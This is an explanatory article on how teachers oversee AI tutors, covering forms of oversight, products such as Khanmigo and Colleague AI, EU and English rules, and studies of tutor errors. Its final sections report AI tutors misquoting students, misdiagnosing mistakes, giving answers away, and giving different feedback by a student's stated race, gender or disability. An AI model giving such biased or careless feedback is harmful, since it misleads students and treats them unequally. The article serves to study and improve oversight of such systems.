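# Teacher oversight of AI tutors in classrooms

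## What is an AI tutor, and what does it mean to oversee one?

An AI tutor is software that talks with students about their schoolwork. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many AI tutors also comment on written work, suggest grades or write practice exercises. Schools usually adopt them with the assurance that a teacher is in charge, but that can mean anything from an adult reading every message before the student does to no adult reading any of them.

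In a British trial, human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, as it chatted with students on Eedi, a mathematics platform that UK secondary schools use in lessons. One student picked option D, "Impossible", for an event with a probability of 0.9, although such an event happens nine times in ten. The model drafted a friendly reply asking what a probability of 0.9 tells you about how likely something is. This was a sensible question that left the thinking to the student, but the draft misquoted the student's answer as "D) Certain". The supervising tutor changed "Certain" to "Impossible" and sent the message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) prints both versions.

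### How the reply comes about

The Eedi platform sends the model a block of text to generate each one-line draft. The block opens with standing instructions to act as a maths tutor, keep messages short, ask one question at a time and not give the student the answer. The platform then adds details including the question, the option the student chose, the misconception behind that option, the correct working, the student's year group and a predicted quiz score. Examples of good replies come after these details. In one sample block, a Year 9 student has to evaluate 2r² − 4r at r = −2. The block includes the student's wrong answer, the working that leads to 16, and a note that a student with a predicted score of 86% can handle more advanced concepts.

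The model generates text that is likely given everything in the block, rather than looking up the student's answer and pasting it into a template. Likely text is often accurate, but "Certain" is also a plausible word after "So, you're saying", and nothing in the generation process rules it out.

In early tutoring systems such as AutoTutor, people wrote every feedback rule by hand, whereas a developer can now build a fluent tutor from a single prompt (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*). Eedi still uses the older method alongside its chat. Each wrong option on its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, and a student who picks it gets a hint that a person wrote in advance.

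Given enough time, a teacher could read all of those hints before term starts. A language-model tutor generates each reply only after the student has answered, so any check on the reply itself has to happen during or after the lesson.

### Feedback, grading and content generation

AI tutors do three kinds of work that should be treated separately. The UK government makes a similar distinction in *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), its guidance for products in English schools and colleges. It lists content creation, assessment and "digital assistants" such as personal tutors as separate uses, and asks developers to declare which ones apply.

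| Function | Who sees the output first | How fast it acts | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | The student, unless a teacher reads drafts | Within seconds in a chat | Only with a further message; the student has already read the first one |
| Grading | The teacher, or the student if the software releases grades itself | On release, with effects that can last months | Yes, until someone else has acted on the grade |
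| Content generation | Usually the teacher who asked for it | When the teacher hands it out | Easily before use; afterwards a whole class has seen it |

The same small error has different consequences in each row. A misquoted answer in a chat confuses one student for perhaps a minute. If a grader misreads an answer in the same way, the student loses a mark and may never find out why. A worksheet whose answer key says that a probability of 0.9 means "certain" misleads thirty students at once, although the teacher had all evening to check it.

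The consequences of a grading error depend largely on the purpose of the assessment. Formative assessment, such as a practice quiz or comments on a first draft, guides further learning, while summative assessment produces a grade of record. A wrong score on a practice quiz can lead a student to revise the wrong topic, but it does not appear on a report card.

The functions also overlap in practice. An AI tutor that writes a new practice question during a conversation is generating content, but it delivers that content as quickly as feedback and without a teacher seeing it first. So it makes more sense to ask who sees an output, and when, than which feature produced it.

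### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when their professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A teacher who happens to glance at a screen is not overseeing the AI under this definition, because oversight has to be deliberate and someone has to be responsible for it.

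*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that someone given the job of oversight must also meet to do it effectively: the power to change what happens, knowledge of what is happening and what would help, enough self-control to carry the action out, and the intention to reduce the risk. Eedi's tutor could edit the message, knew what the student had really answered, was paying attention, and cared whether the message was right. If any one of these had been missing, "Certain" would have gone out. A teacher with thirty chats open may have an edit button in each one but not know what is happening or what would help.

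Two more terms help in comparing arrangements. A *checkpoint* is any point at which a person or a second program can stop, change or reverse what the AI tutor does. The tutor's *unsupervised authority* is the set of actions it is allowed to take that reach a student or a record before any adult has looked at them.

### Forms of oversight, from the tightest to none

In the order below, the machine's authority rises from one form to the next.

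1. *Prior approval.* A person reads each draft and approves, edits or replaces it before the student sees it. Eedi's tutor worked this way, so the student never saw the word "Certain". The platform in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) applies the same method to written comments: a model drafts a comment on each short answer, and the teacher accepts, edits or rewrites it before delivery. The AI has no unsupervised authority over what the student reads, and the price is some of the reviewer's time for every draft.

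2. *Live watching.* Messages go straight to the student while an adult follows the conversations on a screen and can break in at once. The student would have read "Certain". A watching teacher could have put it right within seconds, provided this was the conversation in view.

3. *Alerts.* Nobody watches continuously, and the software notifies an adult when it detects a warning sign. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2021* gives the example of a student who progresses more slowly than expected. The English standards call for alerts about harmful content and about disclosures that suggest a child may be at risk. A misquoted answer matches none of these. An alert might have followed if the student then got stuck, but the teacher would have arrived to find a stuck student, with the wrong word some way up the conversation.

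4. *Later review.* A person reads conversations, summaries or grades after they have reached students. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who each had to comment on at least five logged student–AI conversations a week. A reviewer of this kind could have found the slip days later. The logs in that course carried no names, so the reviewer could have reported the error but not gone back to the student.

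5. *Random sampling.* A person reads only a share of the logs, drawn by chance. If a school reads one conversation in twenty, the exchange about 0.9 had a 5% chance of coming up. That is little use to the student concerned. Sampling is better suited to estimating how often the tutor errs, because the draw does not depend on the software noticing that something went wrong.

6. *No oversight.* The student works with the AI alone, an arrangement that NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from a Stanford tutoring research group, terms "AI-only tutoring". The student would have had to notice the misquotation unaided. A confident student objects. A student who is already unsure what 0.9 means might take "Certain" for a hint.

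Schools can combine these. *Routing* means sending only some cases to a human, and those cases can be chosen by the machine's confidence, by a warning sign or at random. Alerts, random sampling and a grader that passes on only the essays it scores with low confidence are all examples. If cases are chosen by the machine's confidence, no human reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

The largest step in the list is from prior approval to live watching. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes it as the difference between a gate, which releases no output until a person acts, and a switch, which lets output through by default but allows a person to step in. If the adult is out of the room, a tutor with a gate stops responding, while one with a switch continues.

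A gate differs from later review in whether the teacher checks the AI's output before students see it, not in how much time passes before the check. Suppose an AI grader marks essays on Monday and the teacher reads the grades on Friday. This is a gate if students see nothing until the teacher releases the grades, and later review if they saw their grades on Monday. In a chat, later review can improve the tutor's future messages but can't change those already sent. With grading, a teacher can still correct a recorded grade after students have seen it.

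Sources disagree on whether a gate counts as oversight. Faas and colleagues, who follow Baum and Laux, use the word only for the switch and argue that routine approval at a gate provides no oversight. NSSA uses the word more broadly and counts the Eedi trial, where tutors approved every message, as human oversight. The broader use fits schools better, because a teacher who approves drafts and a teacher who reads logs are trying to prevent the same harms. But the warning about routine approval is a good one. Prior approval is first on the list because of the power it gives reviewers, who may not use that power well.

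### Limits set in advance

A teacher can also restrict an AI tutor before any student logs in. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which teachers write a chatbot's purpose and rules in their own words. Each time the model replies, the software places that text ahead of the conversation and the student's question. Other limits are built into the product. Under the English standards, for instance, products should not give full solutions by default, and switching from a coaching mode to one that gives answers more freely should involve some friction or a teacher's approval.

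Limits of this kind shape what the tutor may do in general, whereas the six forms of oversight deal with what it has done or is about to do. The limits are therefore not a seventh form, but they can accompany any of the six, including the last. A tutor can follow its instructions and still be wrong. Eedi's instructions were in force when LearnLM drafted its reply about 0.9, and the draft followed the ones about asking a single question and not giving away the answer, but it was wrong about what the student had said. Written rules are also only more text for the model to predict from, and Riahi and colleagues note that they do not guarantee its behaviour.

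A checkpoint can also be automated. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) proposes a second program that reviews AI feedback before students receive it, along with periodic human audits and rules for escalating feedback that fails the review. A program that compared the quoted option with the recorded one would have stopped "Certain" without an adult present, but it would not have assessed whether the question that followed was worth asking.

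### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Every form of oversight except the last relies on a person noticing mistakes, and people sometimes miss mistakes in AI output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes as a "tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

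*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means overruling it when it is right. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a tutor who approved "Certain" might instead have been in a hurry, or might not have had the student's answer on the screen. Under-reliance gets less attention, but it also harms students, such as when a teacher who distrusts the software rewrites a good question into a worse one.

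Two easily confused figures describe how a reviewer behaves. The *approval rate* is the share of drafts or grades that the reviewer accepts unchanged. The *detection rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches.

Suppose an AI tutor drafts 100 messages, 10 of which contain an error. One teacher changes 12 messages, correcting 4 of the errors and altering 8 messages that were fine. Another teacher also changes 12, but corrects all 10 errors and alters only 2 messages that were fine. Both teachers have an approval rate of 88%, but the first has a detection rate of 40% and the second has a detection rate of 100%. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish them. It also counts all changes equally, so deleting a stray emoji lowers it as much as correcting a false statement.

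The approval rate is easy to collect because the software logs every edit. The detection rate is harder to measure because somebody has to know where the errors were, including the ones the reviewer missed. One way is to have experts re-read everything afterwards. Another is to plant *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among the real outputs, and count how many the reviewer finds.

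## What may AI tutors do in schools today without a teacher's approval?

The school platforms Khanmigo, Colleague AI Classroom and SchoolAI let an AI talk with students without a teacher approving each reply. In the Eedi trial, by contrast, a human tutor released every message. Colleague AI Classroom leaves final grades to the teacher, and EU law reserves its heavier duties for AI that influences them. Neither EU law nor England's official standards specify how many conversations a teacher must read or what share of the AI's errors a reviewer must catch.

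### Khanmigo

Khanmigo is the AI tutor from Khan Academy, an American nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises. A student can ask for help during an exercise or submit an essay to its Writing Coach, and Khanmigo replies without a teacher approving the response first.

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports an average of 269,000 interactions with Khanmigo each weekday in the 2025–26 school year, and more than 108 million since it launched in 2023. Only around 15% of students with access engage with it. Khan Academy also advertises that its classroom platform helps 1.3 million students, but that figure includes everyone on the platform, even students who never open the tutor.

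The low uptake led Khan Academy to redesign Khanmigo. Students had to ask the older version for help, but the new one offers it when the software judges that a student needs it. It can also suggest going back to an earlier skill if the student's record shows a gap. Khan Academy piloted these changes with some districts and planned to extend them to all its district partners in summer 2026. Its announcement doesn't mention teachers approving when the software offers help or which skill it suggests.

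Khan Academy gives teachers usage reports, results on any Khanmigo activities they have assigned, and each student's full chat history. A separate tool summarises the topics a student has discussed, such as "spider legs, multiplication". The summary helps teachers spot students who are off task, but it doesn't show whether the explanation of multiplication was right. To check that, a teacher has to read the student's chat history.

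Alerts don't fill this gap, because they concern conduct and safety. According to Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*, a moderation system monitors all student conversations and issues two levels of alert. Profanity, light bullying and off-topic behaviour trigger a standard alert to the teacher. Violent threats, signs of self-harm and highly explicit content trigger a more serious alert if OpenAI's moderation tool gives them a high-confidence score. Serious alerts also go to administrators, but only those the district has manually added to a list, which starts out empty. Khan Academy names no trigger for a wrong explanation, so no one would be alerted if Khanmigo taught a student that a negative times a negative is negative.

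A teacher can switch Khanmigo off only temporarily. Khan Academy's *How do I disable or turn off Khanmigo for my students?* describes a "Focus mode" that blocks the tutor for a whole class or for chosen students for up to four hours, after which Khanmigo comes back automatically. This suits a teacher who wants an hour of unaided work, but one who has lost confidence in the tutor would have to keep setting the timer, because the instructions offer teachers no permanent switch.

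Parents can also read their own child's transcripts, as Khan Academy's *How is my child's privacy and security protected* explains. A parent has one child's chats to follow, while a teacher may have a hundred students' chats, but many parents will be less able to judge the mathematics.

### Colleague AI Classroom

Colleague AI Classroom uses AI in grading as well as in conversation. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in spring 2025, in which 21 teachers in Washington State used the platform with more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12. Several of the paper's authors work for Colleague AI, and the findings are based on teachers' reports and platform logs, with no direct classroom observation.

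The platform has four features, and they differ in how much reaches a student unread.

| Feature | What students receive before a teacher reads it | What the teacher can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching Aide (class discussion) | Every reply after an opening message that all students share | Live conversations, which the teacher can join, and summaries |
| AI Tutor (homework and test preparation) | Every reply | Saved conversations and summaries |
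| AI grading | Comments and a score, if the teacher allows instant access | The student's work, the comments and the score |
| Student Growth Insights | Nothing, since the report goes to the teacher | Common questions, misconceptions and progress, by class and by student |

Teachers set up the Teaching Aide themselves by writing instructions about the topic and how the AI should discuss it. They can try the conversation as a student would before the class does. During the pilot, 18 teachers created 114 of these conversations and could follow the class on a dashboard in real time. The AI Tutor, which students use outside lessons, relies on later review instead.

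It is harder to say whether the grading feature acts without a teacher's approval. Liu and colleagues stress that teachers "retain full authority over final grades". The logs show that before teachers used that authority, the AI had graded 92.2% of submitted work in the median classroom, and over 80% in more than three quarters of classrooms. Students submitted 936 pieces of work. Grading began when someone clicked a button, and teachers could allow students to do this themselves.

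A teacher must approve the final grade, but when instant access is on, students can see the AI's first score without that approval. If the AI gives an essay 6 out of 10 and the teacher later raises it to 8, the record is corrected, but the student may already have rewritten the good parts.

It can make sense to let AI tutors comment on students' drafts without a teacher's approval. One teacher asked students to submit a first draft to the AI, revise it in response to the comments and hand in a final version. Two thirds of that class submitted more than once, compared with an average of 8.7% across classrooms. If the teacher had needed to approve each set of comments, the students would have waited longer to start revising.

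Liu and colleagues mention dashboards and summaries in their description of the four features, but no automatic alerts. Teachers could decline any feature, as three did with the Teaching Aide, and they prepared a version of each activity without AI for students who opted out. These choices were conditions of a voluntary study, and a school that buys the platform may not offer them to its teachers or students.

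### Other products

SchoolAI, another American platform, hosts student conversations in "Spaces". SchoolAI's *From classroom AI to district AI* (2026) announces tools for district administrators, due for full release by early September 2026. Districts decide in advance who receives critical alerts, and each alert links to the student's conversation so that the recipient doesn't have to search through logs. The trigger is again something the student reveals. The company gives the example of a student who "shares something concerning".

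In England, Third Space Learning offers Skye, an AI maths tutor that talks with pupils aloud. Its guide for school leaders, *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*, says that most schools probably allow AI in some form already and that letting a tool speak directly to pupils is "a bigger step". Speech also makes prior approval less practical, because a twenty-second delay that a pupil may not notice in a typed reply would ruin a conversation if it followed every spoken sentence.

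Teachers have more room to oversee practice materials than chats. In August 2026 Google and Khan Academy launched practice materials built with Google's Gemini model. Carter (2026), in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*, describes these materials as "teacher-controlled". Developers lose little by having a teacher read a worksheet before students use it, but the same review in a chat would remove the immediate reply, which is much of what they are selling.

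### Which AI tutors count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Four of the high-risk categories concern education: AI that decides admission, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education someone should receive, or monitors for cheating during tests. The learning outcomes category matters most for AI tutors. It applies "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", according to the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

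The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category using the distinction between summative and formative assessment. An AI grader is high-risk if it affects a final grade, or an intermediate grade that counts towards one. Tutoring systems that give personalised feedback and adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of exercises are not high-risk. Software that students choose to use on their own is also outside the category, unless it leads to a recognised credential.

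A harder example in the draft is a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit, with grades, strengths, weaknesses and recommendations. The reports support formative assessment, but teachers also use them when deciding end-of-term grades, so the Commission classes the assistant as high-risk. Under this reading, a developer can't avoid the rules by describing a product as a feedback tool if its reports are meant to inform grades.

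The draft's exclusion of adaptive systems is less secure. Software that measures what a student has learned and then selects the next exercise seems to use learning outcomes to steer learning, which the Act's wording covers. The Commission excludes it because such software generally makes no final decision about a student's education. That policy is reasonable, but the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and a court could give more weight to the words "steer the learning process".

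An AI grading system can still be high-risk when a teacher stays in charge. The Commission gives the example of a system that analyses assignments and proposes grades. The exemptions cover narrower work, such as averaging existing marks, checking the wording of an exam that a teacher has written, or flagging unusual patterns in a teacher's past grading. A system that profiles individual students can't qualify for an exemption, and the Commission expects AI systems used in education to do such profiling often. A developer who claims an exemption must document the reasons and register the system.

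A different part of the Act bans some uses of AI. For example, schools may not use it to infer students' emotions, even with a teacher's approval, except for medical or safety reasons.

### What the AI Act requires of the overseer

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk education systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament (2026) backed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time to prepare technical standards and other support.

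According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't been modified. A state school that counts as a public authority could therefore use an older AI grader for several more years before the duties apply to the grader.

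Once it applies, Article 14 will require developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's website, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For an AI grader, this means at least that a teacher can see a proposed grade, make sense of it and change it. Having a teacher present is therefore not enough, but Article 14 sets no minimum rate for detecting errors, no limit on how many essays one teacher may oversee and no minimum time per essay.

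Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control. The EU could have written a comparable rule for grades, but it did not.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule that anyone using a high-risk system, including a school, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 leaves schools free to organise their own resources and sets no numerical limit on how much work one person may oversee. A head teacher could give one trained teacher either 30 or 300 AI-graded essays to oversee.

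Automation bias depends partly on working conditions. The AI Act requires developers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, but developers don't control a teacher's workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A warning on the grading screen might satisfy that duty without changing how a tired teacher approves the last forty essays.

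Technical standards could eventually supply the missing measurements. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management. The others are still in development.

### Data protection law and automated decisions

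Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The European Commission notes that AI in education may lead to such decisions. A hint in a chat would hardly qualify, but a final grade is much more likely to if software releases it by itself and it determines whether a student can take an advanced course.

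The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole in which a teacher clicks "approve" on a hundred grades without reading any of them. European data protection authorities have long held that such token involvement does not count, and the test in the UK's amended version of the law is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Testing the quality of involvement is stricter than requiring only that a human be present, but the standard is not measurable because the law does not set how much reading is enough.

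### England's standards and exam rules

England's standards for generative AI products are guidance, written mainly for developers and suppliers. They are much more detailed than the AI Act about what an AI tutor should do in a classroom. *Generative AI* says products should record what students type and what the system replies. It also says a school should have to enter the contact details of its safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, before it can activate a product, so that someone receives serious alerts. Khanmigo's list of administrators, by contrast, is empty by default.

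Teachers should also receive regular figures on how long each student uses the product and how often students ask it to do their thinking for them. Signs of the latter include pasting in text instead of writing an answer and clicking a button to reveal a full solution. Under the standards, products should report how much a student engages in personal and emotional conversations without directly disclosing what the student wrote.

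Time limits give adults their strictest role. In England, products should have a hard limit that students can't bypass. When a student reaches it, the session ends and stays closed until a teacher or administrator resets it. A teacher may override the limit but has to record a reason. Khanmigo's Focus mode serves a different purpose, as a pause that the teacher chooses, and has the opposite default, ending unless the teacher renews it.

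Schools can easily test whether a product meets many of these expectations, such as logging conversations, sending alerts and locking after a time limit. But the standards give few figures. They don't say how long the time limit should be, and they say alerts should arrive "within an agreed timescale", which suppliers and schools settle between them. The standards don't require teachers to read replies before students do, or to read any particular share of the logs later, so a product could meet every expectation about monitoring even if no one at the school opens the dashboard.

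Exam marking has a separate regulator, Ofqual. In 2024 it took the position that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work did not comply with its rules, which call for human judgment. That position does not specify how much of the marking a human must do. It applies only to regulated qualifications, so it does not cover a weekly quiz that a teacher lets an AI grade.

### Rules and guidance in the United States

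American schools have less guidance. In July 2025 the US Department of Education told them they could spend federal money on AI tutoring. It advised that AI should support teachers and not replace them, but gave no test for telling the two apart. Tennessee in 2024 and Ohio in 2025 passed laws requiring school districts to adopt AI policies, which leaves much of the detail of supervision to each district.

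The federal laws that vendors most often cite deal with privacy. SchoolAI, for instance, advertises that it complies with FERPA, which protects education records, and COPPA, which protects young children's data online. Compliance restricts who may see a student's conversation, but it does not require any of those people to read it, and a tutor that complies can still teach incorrect math.

Some authorities have banned AI from schools. *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reported in September that public concern was growing, while districts asked for more resources to introduce the technology safely. A ban is the easiest supervision rule to check because it permits no unsupervised AI, but it gives no guidance to schools that still use AI tutors. For those schools, NSSA recommends carefully evaluating "the depth of unmonitored interaction" before students get direct access to a tool,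 but it does not suggest a limit.

Teachers unions have started to negotiate directly with AI companies. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, November 2026) reported a deal on student privacy between the unions and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law".

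## What do AI tutors get wrong?

A teacher can catch some of an AI tutor's mistakes just by reading its message. Catching others also requires seeing the student's work, or the feedback a different student would have received for the same work. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI tutors nearly always detected that a student had made a mistake, but they were less reliable at finding it and least reliable at giving the student a concrete next step.

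### False statements

A teacher who knows the subject can spot a false statement just by reading the tutor's message. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all 2,389 comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. About 7% contained an error, ranging from small technical inaccuracies to misleading explanations of a concept, even though the platform supplied the correct solution to every question. Seventy students took the exam, so each received more than two faulty comments on average.

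That figure is probably too high for today's tutors. Herklotz and colleagues counted as an error anything that might confuse a first-term student, and the exam took place in January 2024 with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced. The Eedi trial, which used a newer model, recorded only five errors.

The risk of false statements also depends on what a model does when it can't answer a question correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, uses factual questions to measure a model's "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so a model lowers its rate by declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

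Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The rate leaves out every question a model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its statements are false. Out of 100 questions, Carbon answered 58 correctly and about 5 incorrectly. The published scores for Opus 5.5 work out to about 65 correct and 17 incorrect, which is more than three times as many false answers as Carbon gave. Carbon may well be safer for a student who can't tell correct answers from false ones.

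The test covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, so it can't predict how often a tutor will be wrong about fractions. A tutor that receives the correct solution with each question also has less need to guess. And the rates change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. If a vendor changes the model behind its tutor, a school's earlier checks may no longer apply.

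### Misread answers and wrong diagnoses

The misquoted "Certain" in the Eedi trial would have looked fine to anyone who didn't know the student's real answer.

When an AI tutor says "Yes, well done" to a wrong answer, the reply looks harmless until a teacher compares it with the student's work. The student has no reason to complain and moves on to the next question. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* that earlier research found GPT-4 Turbo giving students incorrect feedback. They tested the later GPT-4o on 30 maths problems and found faults in 6 of the conversations, including one in which the model gave a wrong answer. Newer models have since replaced both.

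An AI tutor can also make the opposite mistake by correcting work that was already right. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) instructs human raters that a strong reply should not invent errors.

To notice that an AI tutor has misdiagnosed a mistake, a teacher has to look at the student's working as well as the final answer, and recognise the misconception behind it. Suppose a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the tops and then the bottoms. A tutor that replies "check your addition" has detected the mistake but misdiagnosed it. The student checks that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 3 = 5, and finds nothing to fix.

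*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tests these steps separately. The researchers took conversations from an existing tutoring dataset, had four commercial models write the tutor's next reply, and scored the replies with a program called FATE.

| Model | Identified that there was a mistake | Located the mistake | Provided guidance | Gave an actionable next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
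| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 46.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98% | 75.5% | 90% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78% | 90% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% | 54% |

Even the best model failed to locate the student's mistake in more than a fifth of its replies. A message such as "Not quite, have another look" can pass the first column but fail the second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better, but a school product may still run on an older or cheaper one.

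AI programs do most of the scoring in tests like this, and their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right. *MMTutorBench* (2025) tested maths tutoring from images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.77 across six criteria against 4.41 for GPT-5. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. The scores from two AI judges had a correlation above 0.98, but the correlation between the automated scoring and human experts was only 0.725. AI judges may well share blind spots that an experienced teacher would not have.

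Even with a reliable judge, the result depends on how success is defined. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) follows the whole process of detecting, diagnosing and correcting a misconception. Under exact-match scoring, AI tutors corrected only 42.1% of misconceptions. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound, because exact matching can mark 0.5 wrong when the answer key has 1/2. A looser rule can overcount corrections, because a student can reach the right number and still hold the misconception.

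### Giving the answer away, and help at the wrong time

Giving away the answer can be an error even when everything the AI tutor says is true. To judge whether it was, a teacher has to know whether the student had a fair chance to work out the answer first.

Adak and colleagues explain why it is hard to train a model not to give away answers. A model trained to be correct will usually just give the full answer. In one experiment they describe, rewarding a tutor when a simulated student solved the problem right away led the tutor to reveal more solutions. Stricter teaching rules led students to finish fewer problems in the short term.

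Models also vary widely. *CSTutorBench* (2026) gave 11 small models 17 questions about block-based programming, in which beginners build programs by snapping commands together. On one criterion, two models that consistently handed over the solution scored 6%, while the three best scored 81%. Size did not reliably predict overall quality. DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 77%, while Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion, scored 52%. However, DeepSeek-R1's score is somewhat uncertain because an AI judge did the scoring, and in a check of four models it disagreed with human reviewers most about DeepSeek-R1.

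AI tutors can also give correct help at the wrong moment. In five of the six faulty GPT-4o conversations that Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found, the model stated the right answer without checking whether the student agreed. A teacher who read only that message would see a correct solution, and would have to read back through the conversation to discover that the student had shown no sign of understanding it.

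Good timing depends on estimating what the student already knows, but many research tutors don't do this explicitly. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues examined, 20 modelled the student's knowledge and only 14 used that model to choose what the tutor did next.

### Different feedback for the same work

Some errors are visible only when many messages are compared. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They then repeated the request, adding one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American," and looked for words that became more or less common when the description changed.

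When the prompt described a student as learning English, the models commented more on spelling, verbs and vocabulary. They used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often, although the essays hadn't changed. For students described as having a learning disability, the models gave more praise, used simpler language and suggested shorter sentences.

Race had a similar effect. Comments to Hispanic students stressed standard English, even though the prompt contained nothing about their language. One comment to an Asian student recommended a capital "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Black students received more praise for personal experience, and one comment suggested writing about "young Black leaders". White students received more comments about evidence and structure. Girls got messages such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while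 feedback to boys focused on evidence and reasoning.

Tan and colleagues measured the size of these shifts by calculating what share of the feedback consisted of the 20 most distinctive words for each description. That share rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% for English learners, from 3.3% to 6.6% for students with a learning disability, and from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students. Part of each increase comes from the method, because the researchers picked the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. The change in what the comments were about is better evidence than the exact percentages. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects.

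Some differences in feedback may be useful. A teacher might want extra language help for a student who is learning English, but in this study that help displaced comments on the argument. Students described as below standard received brief corrections, while those described as above standard received suggestions for developing their ideas. Vendors can easily leave race out of a prompt, but achievement is harder to omit because personalisation often depends on it. The Eedi prompt, for example, included a predicted quiz score.

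The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 3, all since replaced by newer models. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) tested six models, including the newer GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have also been replaced. In one experiment, the prompt attributed the same essay to John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between the versions. They compared these distances with those from 5,000 random shuffles of the feedback.

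GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B gave significantly different feedback to John and Emily. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini and large for Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues left out the author's gender and swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as changing "cowboys" to "cowgirls". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount, while the reverse change had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence of bias against students, because the swapped words describe people in the essay, not its author. The researchers also used different essays for the two changes, which could explain part of the difference in effect.

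Distance can show that two pieces of feedback differ but not which is better, so Du and colleagues also read samples of the feedback. They found that male cues led to more phrasing that left choices to the student, while female cues led to more controlling phrasing.

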